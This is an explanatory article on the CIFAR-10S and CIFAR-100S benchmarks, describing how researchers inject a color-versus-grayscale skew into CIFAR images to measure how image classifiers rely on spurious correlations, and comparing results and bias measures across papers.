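# Synthetic bias benchmarks such as CIFAR-10S and CIFAR-100S: how they are built and what they can show about fairness

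## What biased training data means and why researchers inject the bias themselves

CIFAR-10S and CIFAR-100S are collections of small photographs for testing how image-recognition models behave when their training data contain a misleading pattern. Researchers build them from the standard datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by turning many of the pictures gray, so that during training some kinds of object appear mostly in color and others mostly in grayscale. Color doesn't change what the object is, but a model trained on these pictures tends to use it as a clue, and the benchmarks measure how much. Wang, Qinami and colleagues introduced CIFAR-10S in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (2019) as a simple setting for comparing methods of reducing bias.

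Image classification means assigning a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". A model learns to do this from a training set of correctly labeled pictures. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible, and researchers then count its correct answers on a test set of new pictures. Plain training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes only the average error, so the model can use any feature of the picture that lowers that error.

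Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 color photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The training set holds 50,000 of them (5,000 per class) and the test set 10,000 (1,000 per class). Each photograph is represented by 3,072 numbers, the red, green and blue values of its 1,024 pixels. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size but divides them into 100 classes, each with only 500 training images and 100 test images. Because classes are equal in size within each dataset, no class gains an advantage from being common. None of the CIFAR-10 classes is a kind of person. CIFAR-100 includes baby, boy, girl, man and woman, but these are classes for the model to predict, just like otter and tractor.

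### Class, group and skew

The worry behind these benchmarks comes from photographs of people. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) examined imSitu, a dataset whose labels record an activity and who is doing it. The cook was a man in 33% of the training images of cooking and a woman in the rest. In this example, cooking is the class, which is what the model should recognize. The cook's gender, as annotators perceived it, is the group, which should make no difference to whether the picture shows cooking. The skew of a class is the share of its training images that belong to its larger group, so cooking has a skew of 67%.

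*Rethinking Debiasing* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines a spurious correlation as one that holds in the training data but not in the test data, because the correlated features have no causal connection. For example, rock walls appear with climbing in many photo collections, but people also climb indoors and on ice. Under this definition, nobody can tell from the training set alone whether a correlation is spurious, because that also depends on the data the model is later used on. A correlation between women and cooking misleads a model if it is later used on images that show as many men cooking as women.

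Some correlations do hold outside the dataset, so collecting more pictures will not remove them. Wang and colleagues give the example of activities that one gender performs more often, where a representative sample is skewed. In the survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision*, Dehdashtian, He and colleagues (2024) call this intrinsic dependence. In such cases, a model has to give up some accuracy to make its predictions independent of the group, which it does not have to do when the correlation is purely spurious.

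### Three things people call bias

Dehdashtian and colleagues also warn that researchers have "overloaded" the word "bias". It can mean a correlation in the data, which is how Kuang and colleagues use it. It can mean a model's reliance on that correlation, as when a model is more likely to answer "cooking" because it sees a woman. Or it can mean unfair treatment of people, such as a lender turning down reliable borrowers from one group or a face-analysis system failing more often on people with dark skin.

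How strongly a model relies on a correlation is separate from how strong that correlation is in its training data. Zhao and colleagues studied a model trained on imSitu to name both the activity in an image and the person doing it. Only 16% of its cooking predictions had a man as the cook, half the share in the training data. When they constrained the model's predictions to stay closer to the training ratios, the figure rose to 20%, even though the training images were the same.

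Relying on a shortcut is also different from being unfair. Dehdashtian and colleagues give the example of a system that should recognize the same person across several cameras and does so by matching clothes. This shortcut will fail the next day, when people have changed, but the failure need not fall on any particular demographic group. Conversely, a system may be unfair without relying on a shortcut. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) refuse to endorse automated gender recognition because it forces people into two categories and can harm those who fit neither, an objection that would still apply if error rates were equal.

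CIFAR-10S and similar benchmarks create a correlation in the data and measure how much a model relies on it. Mistaking a gray truck for a ship harms no one. It is disputed whether we can learn anything about unfair treatment of people from this measurement.

Researchers who want to put a number on unfairness usually start from one of two criteria. Write Y for the true class, Ŷ for the model's prediction and G for the group. Demographic parity holds when the model predicts each class equally often in every group:

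P(Ŷ = y | G = g) = P(Ŷ = y | G = g′)

Equalized odds, a criterion from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, holds when the model predicts each class equally often in every group among cases that share the same true class:

P(Ŷ = y | Y = y*, G = g) = P(Ŷ = y | Y = y*, G = g′)

For a lender, demographic parity requires equal approval rates across groups, while equalized odds requires equal rates separately among people who will repay and among people who will not. If repayment rates differ between groups, even a perfect forecast violates demographic parity, which is one reason Hardt and colleagues reject that criterion. But on a balanced test set, where every class has equally many images from each group, a perfect model satisfies both criteria, and any model that satisfies equalized odds also satisfies demographic parity.

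A model that labels every image "frog" treats color and grayscale images alike, but it is useless. In *Fairness in visual recognition*, their slides for a talk that covered CIFAR-10S, Russakovsky, Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore warn readers to beware of papers that report equal error rates without overall accuracy.

Both criteria also use only the joint statistics of prediction, true class and group. As Hardt and colleagues point out, two systems with identical statistics can work in quite different ways, one intuitively fair and the other not. Neither criterion can therefore identify the cause of a gap between groups.

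### Why collected photographs make reliance hard to measure

Knowing how strong a correlation was in the training data helps researchers find out how far a model relies on it, but that strength can be hard to measure in collected photographs. Zhao and colleagues took gender labels for COCO, a large set of everyday scenes, from captions that mention a man or a woman, and discarded pictures whose captions mention both. The resulting counts therefore reflect what caption writers chose to mention.

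Even with perfect labels, researchers would still have to choose how to measure bias. Kuang and colleagues found that some earlier papers used the share of a class that belongs to a group, while others used the share of a group that belongs to a class. These measures can differ widely. In CIFAR-10S, where 95% of each class's training images come from one group, the first measure gives 95%. The second gives 19%, because most of the color images are split among five classes.

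Neither measure accounts for how common the group is overall. Meister and colleagues found that 69.2% of the COCO images with a gender label are labeled "male". An object that appears with men 69% of the time therefore has no association with gender, but Zhao and colleagues' cutoff of one half would mark it as leaning male.

A worse problem is that groups of people differ in many ways at once. Meister and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the gender label of COCO images from less and less information. They scored them by AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random image with one label above a random image with the other; guessing gives 50%. The full image gave 93.4%. With the whole person hidden behind a rectangle, the background still gave 70.8%. The average red, green and blue values of the image alone gave 58.0%, probably because many of the men stand on grassy sports fields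 and many of the women appear close up. Average color is weak evidence about any single photograph, but a model can use it across a whole dataset. A model that seems to respond to gender may therefore be responding to the color of the background.

Audits of finished systems have the same problem. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial gender classifiers on portraits of parliamentarians from Scandinavia and Africa and found the highest error rates for women with dark skin. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, pointed out that almost none of the light-skinned women in those portraits have short hair, so hair length varies along with skin color. They generated artificial faces that differ in chosen attributes while the others stay as constant as possible, and had people check the results. Tests on the portraits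 suggested biases by gender and skin color, while tests on the matched faces suggested biases by gender, hair length, age and facial hair.

This shows that an engineer who read the portrait results as a causal finding might collect the wrong extra training data. It does not rule out bias in the commercial systems, because Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the matched faces on their own classifiers.

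Ideally, researchers would have a counterfactual image showing the same kitchen, pose and light, with a man in place of the woman. No such photograph exists, and generating one is possible but laborious. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) needed 555,000 human annotations for a test set of 10,200 artificial faces. The conceptual problem is that a counterfactual should also change whatever else would have differed because of the person's gender. There is no agreed list of those differences, which might include clothes, hair or the choice of dish.

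### What injecting the bias makes possible

Converting photographs to grayscale avoids most of these problems. The researcher sets the strength of the correlation by choosing how many images of each class to convert, so it doesn't have to be estimated. The conversion doesn't change the animal or vehicle, its pose or its background. One line of code produces the counterfactual, and the CIFAR-10S test set contains every image in both color and grayscale. Wang and colleagues say they built the dataset to have this control, and that it avoids "the usual difficulties of quantifying bias".

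They count it as a further advantage that a color image contains strictly more information than its gray copy. This gives a clear expectation of which version should be easier to classify. But because the two groups are not equally easy, a small difference in accuracy between them may have nothing to do with the skew.

In *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for injecting bias deliberately, with a focus on medicine. Real scans contain patterns that a model can use but no human knows about. If a mitigation method narrows the gap between two groups of patients, nobody can tell whether it corrected the true source of the gap.

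They therefore generated 2,002 artificial brain scans by deforming a template. One local deformation represented disease. Another, in a different region, marked membership in a made-up group and appeared in 70% of the diseased brains and 30% of the healthy ones. They made three versions of the dataset with the same simulated patients: one without the group deformation, one with it next to the diseased region, and one with it in the opposite hemisphere. Then they trained the same network on each version from the same starting weights.

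Small gaps between the groups appeared even in the version with no group deformation, because the simulated patients were not perfectly matched. After Stanley and colleagues subtracted these gaps, the share of diseased brains that the model detected still differed between the groups by about 22 percentage points when the deformation was close to the disease and about 17 points when it was far away. Researchers cannot make this subtraction with real patients, because they cannot scan the same people again without the bias.

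Overall accuracy, meanwhile, rose from 84.8% without the group deformation to 87.7% with the near one and 86.8% with the far one. The test scans had the same 70/30 split as the training scans, so the shortcut improved accuracy, and anyone who looked only at accuracy would have preferred the models that used it. The shortcut gives no such advantage on a balanced test set like the one in CIFAR-10S.

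Researchers still inject bias into data, now often to test the methods used to detect it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) adds known defects to tabular and medical data to test whether each of several detection measures responds only to the defect it is meant to detect. Nearly all did, though one measure barely changed on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal-risk scores. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) applies a bias-finding method to models trained on colored digits. The method identified color in the models that had learned to use it and raised no false alarms in the models that had not. Suppressing the bias it found was less successful, and in some configurations accuracy fell for the worst-off combination of class and group. Both the success and the failure were easier to see because the bias in the data was known.

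Other researchers inject bias to study how it spreads. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues, 2025) simulates loan applications from two demographic groups. *Exploring Entropy-based Active Learning for Fair Brain Segmentation* (2026) uses the same brain-scan generator as Stanley and colleagues, with one setting for weak bias and another for strong bias.

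Datasets built with this much control are less like the photographs that prompted the worry. Russakovsky and colleagues present the CIFAR experiment as a "toy illustration" of how to make a classifier ignore a *known* spurious correlation, but the correlations in collected data are often not fully known. *VB-Mitigator* (2025), a software package for comparing mitigation methods, lists datasets of both kinds. For Biased-MNIST, a set of colored digits, it gives one bias and its exact strength, from 99% to 99.9%. For ImageNet-9, which consists of ordinary photographs, it names background and texture as the kinds of bias but gives their number and strength as "unknown".

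## How CIFAR-10S is built and what ordinary training does on it

CIFAR-10S is CIFAR-10 with some of the photographs converted to grayscale. Wang and colleagues keep all 50,000 training photographs, their labels and the ten equally sized classes. In each of five classes, they convert 250 of the 5,000 photographs and leave 4,750 in color. In each of the other five, they convert 4,750 and leave 250 in color.

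| Training images | Color | Grayscale | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five color-majority classes | 23,750 | 1,250 | 25,000 |
| Five gray-majority classes | 1,250 | 23,750 | 25,000 |
| All ten classes | 25,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 |

The equal column totals matter because a model trained mostly on color images might do worse on gray ones simply from having fewer of them to learn from.

Converting a picture to grayscale replaces each pixel's red, green and blue values with a single brightness value. This value is a fixed weighted sum of the three, commonly 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. Storing it three times keeps the original format, so the same network can process color and grayscale pictures. Anyone rebuilding the dataset should pick the 250 exceptions in each class at random, because if they were all night scenes, for example, darkness would become a second clue alongside color.

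Wang and colleagues score the color and grayscale copies of the 10,000 test images separately, then average the results. Because both copies show the same animals and vehicles, a difference between the scores cannot come from one copy having harder subjects. Later papers keep this design with small changes. *The Impact of Generalization Techniques* (2024) extends it to the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, while *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) combines the two copies into one test set of 20,000 images and uses a skew of 90%.

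### How much color reveals about the class

Of the 25,000 color training images, 23,750 (95%) belong to the five color-majority classes. A color training image is therefore very likely to come from one of those classes, but its being in color doesn't help identify which one. Guessing the class from this fact alone would be right 19% of the time, compared with 10% for a random guess.

Information theory expresses the strength of such a clue in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Identifying one of ten equally common classes takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. The information that color gives about the class is

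I(class; group) = H(group) − H(group | class) = 1 − h(0.05) ≈ 0.71 bits

Here H(group) is the uncertainty about whether an image is in color, which is one bit because half of the images are. H(group | class) is the uncertainty that remains once the class is known. It equals h(0.05), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), or about 0.29 bits. Color therefore supplies roughly a fifth of the information needed to identify the class of a training image, but none on the balanced test set.

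The figure of 0.71 bits is also how much a network can lower its average penalty in plain training by using only color. The network assigns a probability to each of the ten classes, and its penalty, called cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct class. A network that ignored the picture would do best by giving every class 10%, for an average penalty of 3.32 bits. A network that detected only color could give 19% to each of the five more likely classes and 1% to each of the others, which would lower the average penalty to 2.61 bits.

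Color is also easy to detect. In a gray picture, the red, green and blue values are equal at every pixel, so a network can separate the groups without learning anything about cats or trucks.

### Training on more information, with a worse result

Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network with 18 layers and about 11 million parameters. They trained it from scratch because a network already trained on other photographs might have learned something about color.

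Training ran for 200 passes through the data using stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the network after each small batch of images. The step size began at 0.1 and fell by a factor of ten every 50 passes. A momentum of 0.9 smoothed the adjustments, and a weight decay of 0.0005 kept the network's weights small. The researchers also varied the training images by adding a four-pixel border, cropping a random 32-by-32 square from the result and sometimes mirroring it. These changes don't add or remove color, so the injected clue stays intact.

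They then compared networks trained on three versions of the same photographs. The accuracies below are for the color copy of the test set. The last column converts them into mistakes.

| Training images | Accuracy on color test images | Mistakes in 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10S | 89.0% | 1,100 |
| All grayscale | 93.0% | 700 |
| All color | 95.1% | 490 |

The network trained only on grayscale images scored four percentage points higher on color images than the CIFAR-10S network, whose training set was half color. This gap is much larger than the variation between training runs. Wang and colleagues report averages over five runs, with error bars of two standard deviations, which are 0.5 points for the CIFAR-10S network and 0.2 for the grayscale one. The CIFAR-10S network scored 88.0% on the gray copy of the test set, so its average over both copies was 88.5%.

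Removing color from every training picture lowered accuracy by 2.1 points compared with the all-color network, while removing it from only half of them, in a misleading pattern, lowered accuracy by 6.1 points.

Converting the 25,000 color pictures in CIFAR-10S to gray produces exactly the all-grayscale training set used for the better grayscale network. An engineer who had only CIFAR-10S could therefore have gained four points on color photographs by removing the color before training.

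### Where the mistakes come from

Wang and colleagues explain the result with a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often a model gives each answer for each true class. On the color test images, the CIFAR-10S network favored the five color-majority classes. The researchers write that it "predominantly predicts those classes", but its accuracy limits how strong this tendency can be. Half of the 10,000 test images belong to those classes, so even if all 1,100 mistakes put an image from a gray-majority class into a color-majority one, the color-majority classes would receive 6,100 predictions. The network still recognizes most objects, and color matters mainly when the rest of the image is ambiguous.

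Suppose, for example, that automobiles are a color-majority class and trucks a gray-majority one. The training set then has 4,750 color automobiles and 250 color trucks, a ratio of 19 to 1. If the shapes in a color picture favor "truck" over "automobile" by 9 to 1, someone who ignored color would be 90% sure it was a truck. A model that combined this evidence with the training frequencies would favor "automobile" by 19 to 9, a probability of 68%.

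That answer would be more likely to be right on pictures from the training distribution, but it would be wrong nine times out of ten on the test set, where color trucks are as common as color automobiles. The shapes would have to favor "truck" by more than 19 to 1, or 95%, to outweigh the color. Many photographs are clearer than that, which would explain why accuracy falls only to 89%.

Real networks do not combine evidence this neatly, but the example shows that the shortcut is an expected result of ordinary training, which rewards a model for matching the frequencies in the training data. In CIFAR-10S, those frequencies differ from the ones in the test set.

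The network had only 250 color examples of each gray-majority class, but this shortage does not by itself explain its errors on color pictures of those classes. The all-grayscale network had no color examples of any class and still reached 93.0%, so brightness patterns learned from gray pictures evidently carry over to color ones. The shortage could still contribute if the CIFAR-10S network had come to process color and gray pictures differently, but the skew would then be part of the cause.

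Another possible cause is the mixture of color and gray pictures itself. In *Fair Feature Distillation for Visual Recognition*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained one network on both the color and gray versions of every CIFAR-10 image, which mixes the groups without any skew, and another on a skewed dataset. Only the network trained on skewed data showed a large gap between color and gray images of the same class. The unskewed training set had twice as many pictures, so the comparison is not perfectly matched. But accuracy also fell and the gap grew as they increased the skew, which suggests that the skew is the main cause.

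### Why the problem is invisible during training

The network that Wang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10S reached zero training loss, so it fit even the exceptions, such as the few color images in mostly gray classes. Checking only the training images would therefore not reveal that color skews its predictions.

A test set with the same skew as the training set would show little more. Ganesh (2023), in *An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, used such a test set to study how much models differ when engineers change the random seed or settings such as the learning rate. Overall accuracy varied by only 1.63 percentage points across the models, but accuracy on gray pictures from color-majority classes varied by 11.16 points. The random seed was the most consistent source of this larger variation.

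So two models with nearly the same overall score can differ greatly on the pictures that contradict the shortcut. The exact size of the spread is somewhat uncertain, because a test set with a 95% skew has only about 250 gray pictures from color-majority classes, and each one changes the score by about 0.4 points. Wang and colleagues' test set has 5,000 such pictures, so their measurement is much steadier.

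### The advantages Wang and colleagues claim

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between color and gender "wears thin", but they give three reasons for using the simpler setting. One is that it lets them control the strength of the correlation, though this applies only to the correlation they add. Airplanes in CIFAR-10 already tend to appear against blue sky and deer against green vegetation, and these patterns remain in every picture that keeps its color.

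Another is the extra information in a color picture, which the gray copy loses because different colors can produce the same gray. A method that makes no use of color should reach about 93.0% on color test images. Wang and colleagues would ideally like a network trained on CIFAR-10S to use the genuine color cues as well and approach 95.1%.

It is reasonable to expect a bias correction method to reach the lower reference point, since converting the training set to gray is enough to do so. The upper one is harder to justify as a target because the all-color network was trained on 5,000 color images of every class, while CIFAR-10S has only 250 for each gray-majority class. Some of the gap to 95.1% may therefore come from missing examples, which no bias correction can replace.

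CIFAR-10S should involve no trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Relying on the presence of color causes mistakes on the balanced test set, so a model that stops relying on it should become both more accurate and fairer between the groups. For this reason, Wang and colleagues use average accuracy as their main measure of bias.

This depends on the test set being balanced, and even then accuracy can rise for reasons unrelated to bias. Wang and colleagues raised accuracy from 88.5% to 90.0% by averaging the predictions of five plainly trained networks, which does nothing to target the skew. A higher score on CIFAR-10S is therefore good evidence of reduced reliance on color only when the models are otherwise similar.

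### Which classes are mostly in color

How much harm the shortcut does should depend on both the 95% skew and which five classes are mostly in color. The best available descriptions of that split come from later papers. Ganesh lists airplane, automobile, bird, cat and deer as the color-majority classes, and dog, frog, horse, ship and truck as the gray-majority classes. Jung and colleagues likewise report that Wang and colleagues skewed the first five classes toward color. In the version by Jung and colleagues, the first five are mostly gray instead.

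CIFAR-10 lists its classes alphabetically, so this split would be alphabetical. If the original dataset uses it, four pairs of similar-looking classes fall on opposite sides: cat and dog, automobile and truck, deer and horse, and airplane and ship.

Putting similar classes in different groups could make the measured effect larger. At 32 by 32 pixels, a dog can look much like a cat, so a color clue that favors one over the other by 19 to 1 will often decide between them. A frog and a truck differ so much that the same clue would rarely matter. When two similar classes are in the same group, color doesn't help tell them apart.

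The real colors in the pictures do little to separate the classes in these pairs. *Better May Not Be Fairer* (2022) sorts 1,000 pictures from each CIFAR-10 class by background color. Blue is the most common background for both airplanes (609) and ships (711), and green is the most common for both deer (604) and horses (493). These counts can be used to calculate how often someone who knew only the background color could tell two classes apart, compared with 50% for guessing.

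| Pair of classes | Best accuracy from background color |
|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 55.0% |
| Deer and horse | 55.6% |
| Airplane and ship | 56.2% |
| Automobile and truck | 60.7% |
| Airplane and deer | 83.4% |

The background is a weak clue for the four similar pairs. If the split is alphabetical, though, checking whether a training picture is in color would separate each pair 95% of the time. The injected clue would then be strongest, relative to the natural clues, where the classes are hardest to tell apart. The counts cover only backgrounds, so the colors of the objects themselves may also help.

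The alphabetical split is also unusual in dividing all four pairs. Only 32 of the 252 ways to choose five color-majority classes out of ten, about one in eight, divide all four, and a random choice would divide 2.2 on average. Some splits divide none, such as one that makes the four vehicles and birds mostly color and the remaining animals mostly gray. With that split, color would still carry 0.71 bits about the class, but much of that information would already be available from shape, and the network would probably make fewer mistakes on the balanced test set.

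Jung and colleagues offer some indirect support for this reasoning. They used the alphabetical split in the reverse direction, with a simpler network and a skew of 80%. The gap in accuracy between color and gray images of the same class averaged 15.6 points, but it was 31.3 points for the worst class. We would expect such uneven damage if it depended on how easily each class is confused with one in the other group, though other differences between the classes could produce the same pattern.

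The four-point loss is reliable for the dataset Wang and colleagues built, but another choice of color-majority classes with the same skew could make it noticeably smaller or larger. A direct test would keep the skew at 95% and train the same network on many different choices of these classes. Their follow-up experiments on CIFAR-10S instead change the amount of skew and the kind of image alteration, and the error bars cover only repeated training runs.

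## CIFAR-100S and other variants of the construction

Other researchers have rebuilt CIFAR-10S with different skews, class assignments and numbers of images, often without changing its name. The name CIFAR-100S is used even less consistently. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists CIFAR-10S as a variant of CIFAR for studying bias but includes no 100-class counterpart. At least two teams have since built one, and their datasets differ in almost everything except the use of grayscale.

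### Two datasets called CIFAR-100S

Lee, Jung and Moon (2023), in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation*, call their version Split CIFAR-100S. In continual learning, a model learns several tasks in sequence and should not forget the earlier ones. Split CIFAR-100S divides the 100 classes at random into ten tasks of ten classes. In each task, five classes are mostly in color and five are mostly gray, so a task resembles a small CIFAR-10S with 500 training images per class instead of 5,000. During testing, the model receives each image's task label, so it chooses among that task's ten classes rather than all 100.

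Each task can have its own skew, so the researchers could test whether bias learned in one task spreads to others, and they found that it did. They used seven skew levels, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 50% (no skew) to 99%. If the spacing applies to the skew percentage, the levels are roughly 50%, 56%, 63%, 70%, 79%, 88% and 99%. At 99%, each class has 495 training images from one group and five from the other.

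*The Impact of Generalization Techniques* uses CIFAR-100S to study how privacy protection, accuracy and bias affect one another. In this version, the model chooses among all 100 classes, which are not divided into tasks. Every class has the same skew, which is 95% by default and 75% for comparison. At 95%, a class has 475 training images from its larger group and 25 from its smaller one.

A bias score "on CIFAR-100S" can therefore come from a task with ten classes or one with 100. The skew levels don't match either, because Lee and colleagues use none between about 88% and 99%. When they compare complete training methods over all ten tasks, they also give each task a random skew level, so the averages don't correspond to any single level.

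### What changes with 100 classes

With all 100 classes and a skew of 95%, the group totals are the same as in CIFAR-10S. But each set of 1,250 exceptions to the pattern is spread over 50 classes instead of five, which leaves 25 per class instead of 250.

Color still carries 0.71 bits of information about the class, because that figure depends only on the skew and the equal group totals. Identifying one of 100 equally common classes takes log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits, compared with 3.32 bits for ten classes. Color supplies about 11% of the information needed, down from 21% with ten classes. Someone who knew only whether a training image was in color could guess its class correctly 1.9% of the time, compared with 1% by chance.

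This does not make the color shortcut half as useful. Using color still lowers the average training loss by up to 0.71 bits. If two similar classes have opposite majorities, color still favors one over the other by 19 to 1. CIFAR-100 has many similar classes, grouped into 20 sets of five, such as maple, oak, palm, pine and willow trees. If the color-majority classes were chosen at random, on average two of the other four classes in a set would have the opposite majority from any given class.

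When the ten classes in a Split CIFAR-100S task are drawn at random, only about one in three shares the task with another class from its superclass. A model should therefore use color to tell similar classes apart less often than in the 100-class version at the same skew. Which classes are mostly in color matters in both datasets, but *The Impact of Generalization Techniques* gives only the ratio and doesn't list those classes.

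An experiment on a smaller CIFAR-10S suggests how having fewer images per class might affect accuracy. In *Fair Visual Recognition in Limited Data Regime using Self-Supervision and Self-Distillation*, Mazumder, Singh and Namboodiri (2021) kept 5% of the training images and preserved the 95% skew. The resulting dataset, L-CIFAR-10S, has about 250 images per class, of which 12 or 13 are exceptions. A plainly trained ResNet-18 classified 41.0% of the color test images correctly. The same network reached 65.6% when they converted all its training images to gray. The gap is about 25 percentage points, compared with four on the full dataset.

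The network's mean bias score rose from 0.074 on the full dataset to 0.349. This score ranges from 0 to 0.5 and measures how unevenly the predictions of each class are split between color and gray test images. Color was no more informative than before, so having fewer images must have made the network rely more on color.

Mazumder and colleagues removed majority images as well as exceptions, so their experiment can't show which loss mattered more. CIFAR-100S has few exceptions per class, but a network can still learn general shapes from its 50,000 images, so the shortage of exceptions should do less damage there than in L-CIFAR-10S.

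*The Impact of Generalization Techniques* reports a higher bias score on CIFAR-100S than on CIFAR-10S, 0.21 compared with 0.09 after all the training improvements. But the CIFAR-100S network was also larger and pretrained on ImageNet, a big collection of labeled photographs, while the CIFAR-10S network was trained from scratch. The higher score could therefore come from the additional classes, the different network or the pretraining.

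Results for individual classes are also noisier in CIFAR-100S. Each class has 100 test images, so one changed prediction moves the class's accuracy on the color or gray copy by one percentage point, compared with a tenth of a point in CIFAR-10S.

### Different datasets under the name CIFAR-10S

The reversed version by Jung and colleagues has an 80% skew. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment*, which studies how to compress a training set into a few artificial images, uses a version with a 90% skew.

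The papers also use different measures of bias. Some report the equalized-odds difference, which is the gap between a model's accuracy on color and gray images of the same class, given either as the largest gap in any class or as the average over classes. Lee and colleagues use the bias-flipped misclassification rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that the model gets wrong when only the group changes.

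| Source and dataset | Skew | Classes mostly in color | Test images | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, CIFAR-10S | 95% | First five, according to later papers | Color and gray copies, scored separately | Accuracy, mean bias score |
| Mazumder and colleagues, L-CIFAR-10S | 95% | As in CIFAR-10S | Color and gray copies, scored separately | Accuracy, mean bias score |
| Ganesh, CIFAR10-Skewed | 95% | First five | Same skew as the training set | Accuracy, overall and by group |
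| Jung and colleagues, CIFAR-10S | 80% | Last five | Both copies combined | Accuracy, equalized-odds difference |
| *Fair Dataset Distillation*, CIFAR10-S | 90% | Unspecified | Both copies combined | Accuracy, equalized-odds difference |
| *The Impact of Generalization Techniques*, CIFAR-10S and CIFAR-100S | 95% or 75% | Half of the classes | Color and gray copies, scored separately | Accuracy, mean bias score |
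| Lee and colleagues, Split CIFAR-100S | 50% to 99% | First five in each task | Color and gray copy of each image | Accuracy, bias-flipped misclassification rate |

Accuracy is the easiest result to compare. The color and gray copies of the test set have the same number of images, so the average of their two accuracies equals the accuracy on the combined set. Ganesh's overall accuracy differs because most of the test images used to calculate it agree with the shortcut. Converting one bias measure into another requires more detailed results for each class.

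The reversed direction probably matters less than the lower skew, because similar classes such as cats and dogs are still on opposite sides of the split between color and grayscale. But it does change which classes stay mostly in color. These include frogs and horses in the version by Jung and colleagues, and birds and deer in the usual one.

The plain-training results from Wang and colleagues and from Mazumder and colleagues are the most comparable in the table. They share the same skew, test images, bias measure and network type, so the difference between them mostly reflects the amount of training data.

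Results can differ between papers even when the skew and the measure are the same. At 80% skew, Jung and colleagues' network had an accuracy of 79.6% and a worst-class equalized-odds difference of 31.3 percentage points. At the same skew, *Fair Dataset Distillation* reports 70.7% and 42.7 points for training on the full dataset. Both papers use the combined test set, so the discrepancy must come from something else, such as the network, its training or the class assignment.

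Results can be hard to compare even within one paper. *Fair Dataset Distillation* increases the skew in steps from 60% to 85%, and the difference for full-data training grows at every step, reaching 52.6 points. But in its main results, at 90% skew, the difference is smaller, at 49.0 points, and accuracy is slightly higher. The two experiments probably used different settings.

A low bias score can also come from a weak model. The most basic CIFAR-10S network in *The Impact of Generalization Techniques* has a mean bias score of 0.01, but it classified only 67.3% of the color test images correctly. The network trained by Wang and colleagues has a higher bias score, 0.074, but classified 89.0% correctly. Comparing methods within one experiment, where they share a network and a dataset, is safer than ranking scores from different papers.

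### Choosing the skew

The skew determines both how informative color is and how many exceptions a model can learn from. The table shows these quantities for CIFAR-10S and the 100-class version of CIFAR-100S.

| Skew | Majority to minority | Information from color | Exceptions per class, CIFAR-10S | Exceptions per class, CIFAR-100S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 bits | None (2,500 in each group) | None (250 in each group) |
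| 75% | 3 to 1 | 0.19 bits | 1,250 | 125 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 0.28 bits | 1,000 | 100 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 0.53 bits | 500 | 50 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 0.71 bits | 250 | 25 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 0.92 bits | 50 | 5 |

Raising the skew from 80% to 95% multiplies the information by about 2.6. The seven levels in Split CIFAR-100S are also unevenly spaced, at about 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.12, 0.26, 0.48 and 0.92 bits by the estimate above. The lowest levels barely differ from no skew, and the last step nearly doubles the information.

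Raising the skew also removes exceptions, which many mitigation methods need. A method that fails at 99% skew may be unable to overcome such a strong clue, or it may have too few exceptions. To tell which, a researcher would have to change the size of the dataset too. For example, CIFAR-10S at 97.5% would have 125 exceptions per class, the same number as CIFAR-100S at 75%.

### Choosing what marks the group

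Wang and colleagues also made versions in which, instead of converting the picture to grayscale, they cropped its center, reduced its resolution to 16 by 16 or 8 by 8 pixels, or replaced it with an ImageNet photograph of the same class.

These alterations remove different amounts of information. A CIFAR picture has 3,072 color values, and its gray copy has 1,024 brightness values. A 16-by-16 color picture has 768 values, and an 8-by-8 one has 192. At the lowest resolution, the altered group is much harder to classify regardless of the skew, so a gap in accuracy between the groups is weaker evidence of bias. Cropping removes only the edges, which often show background.

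Using ImageNet photographs changes the design more fundamentally, because the replacement shows a different animal or vehicle, with its own pose and background, and is no longer a counterfactual version of the original. Researchers can still compare accuracy between the two sources, but they can't calculate a bias-flipped misclassification rate. The advantage is that the groups differ in many small ways at once, as collections of photographs often do.

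Bias also depends on how easily a network can recognize the group. *Fair Dataset Distillation* tests this by keeping the skew at 80% and altering one group's images more and more heavily. The mildest change reorders the red, green and blue values. The next adds a thin diagonal line, followed by random noise and another line. The strongest also rotates the picture by 270 degrees, inverts its brightness and adds more noise. When a network trains on the full dataset, the worst-class gap rises from zero, when the groups look identical, to 27 points after the mildest change and 59 after the strongest.

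Reordering the color values is the mildest change and the most revealing, because it can be reversed exactly and so loses no information. The later changes damage the image as well as marking it, so some of the larger gap comes from the images being harder to classify.

A gentler test would fade the color only partly toward gray. Anyone who knows the amount of fading can reverse it, except for rounding error, so a researcher could adjust the fading to make the group easier or harder to recognize while leaving the content almost intact.

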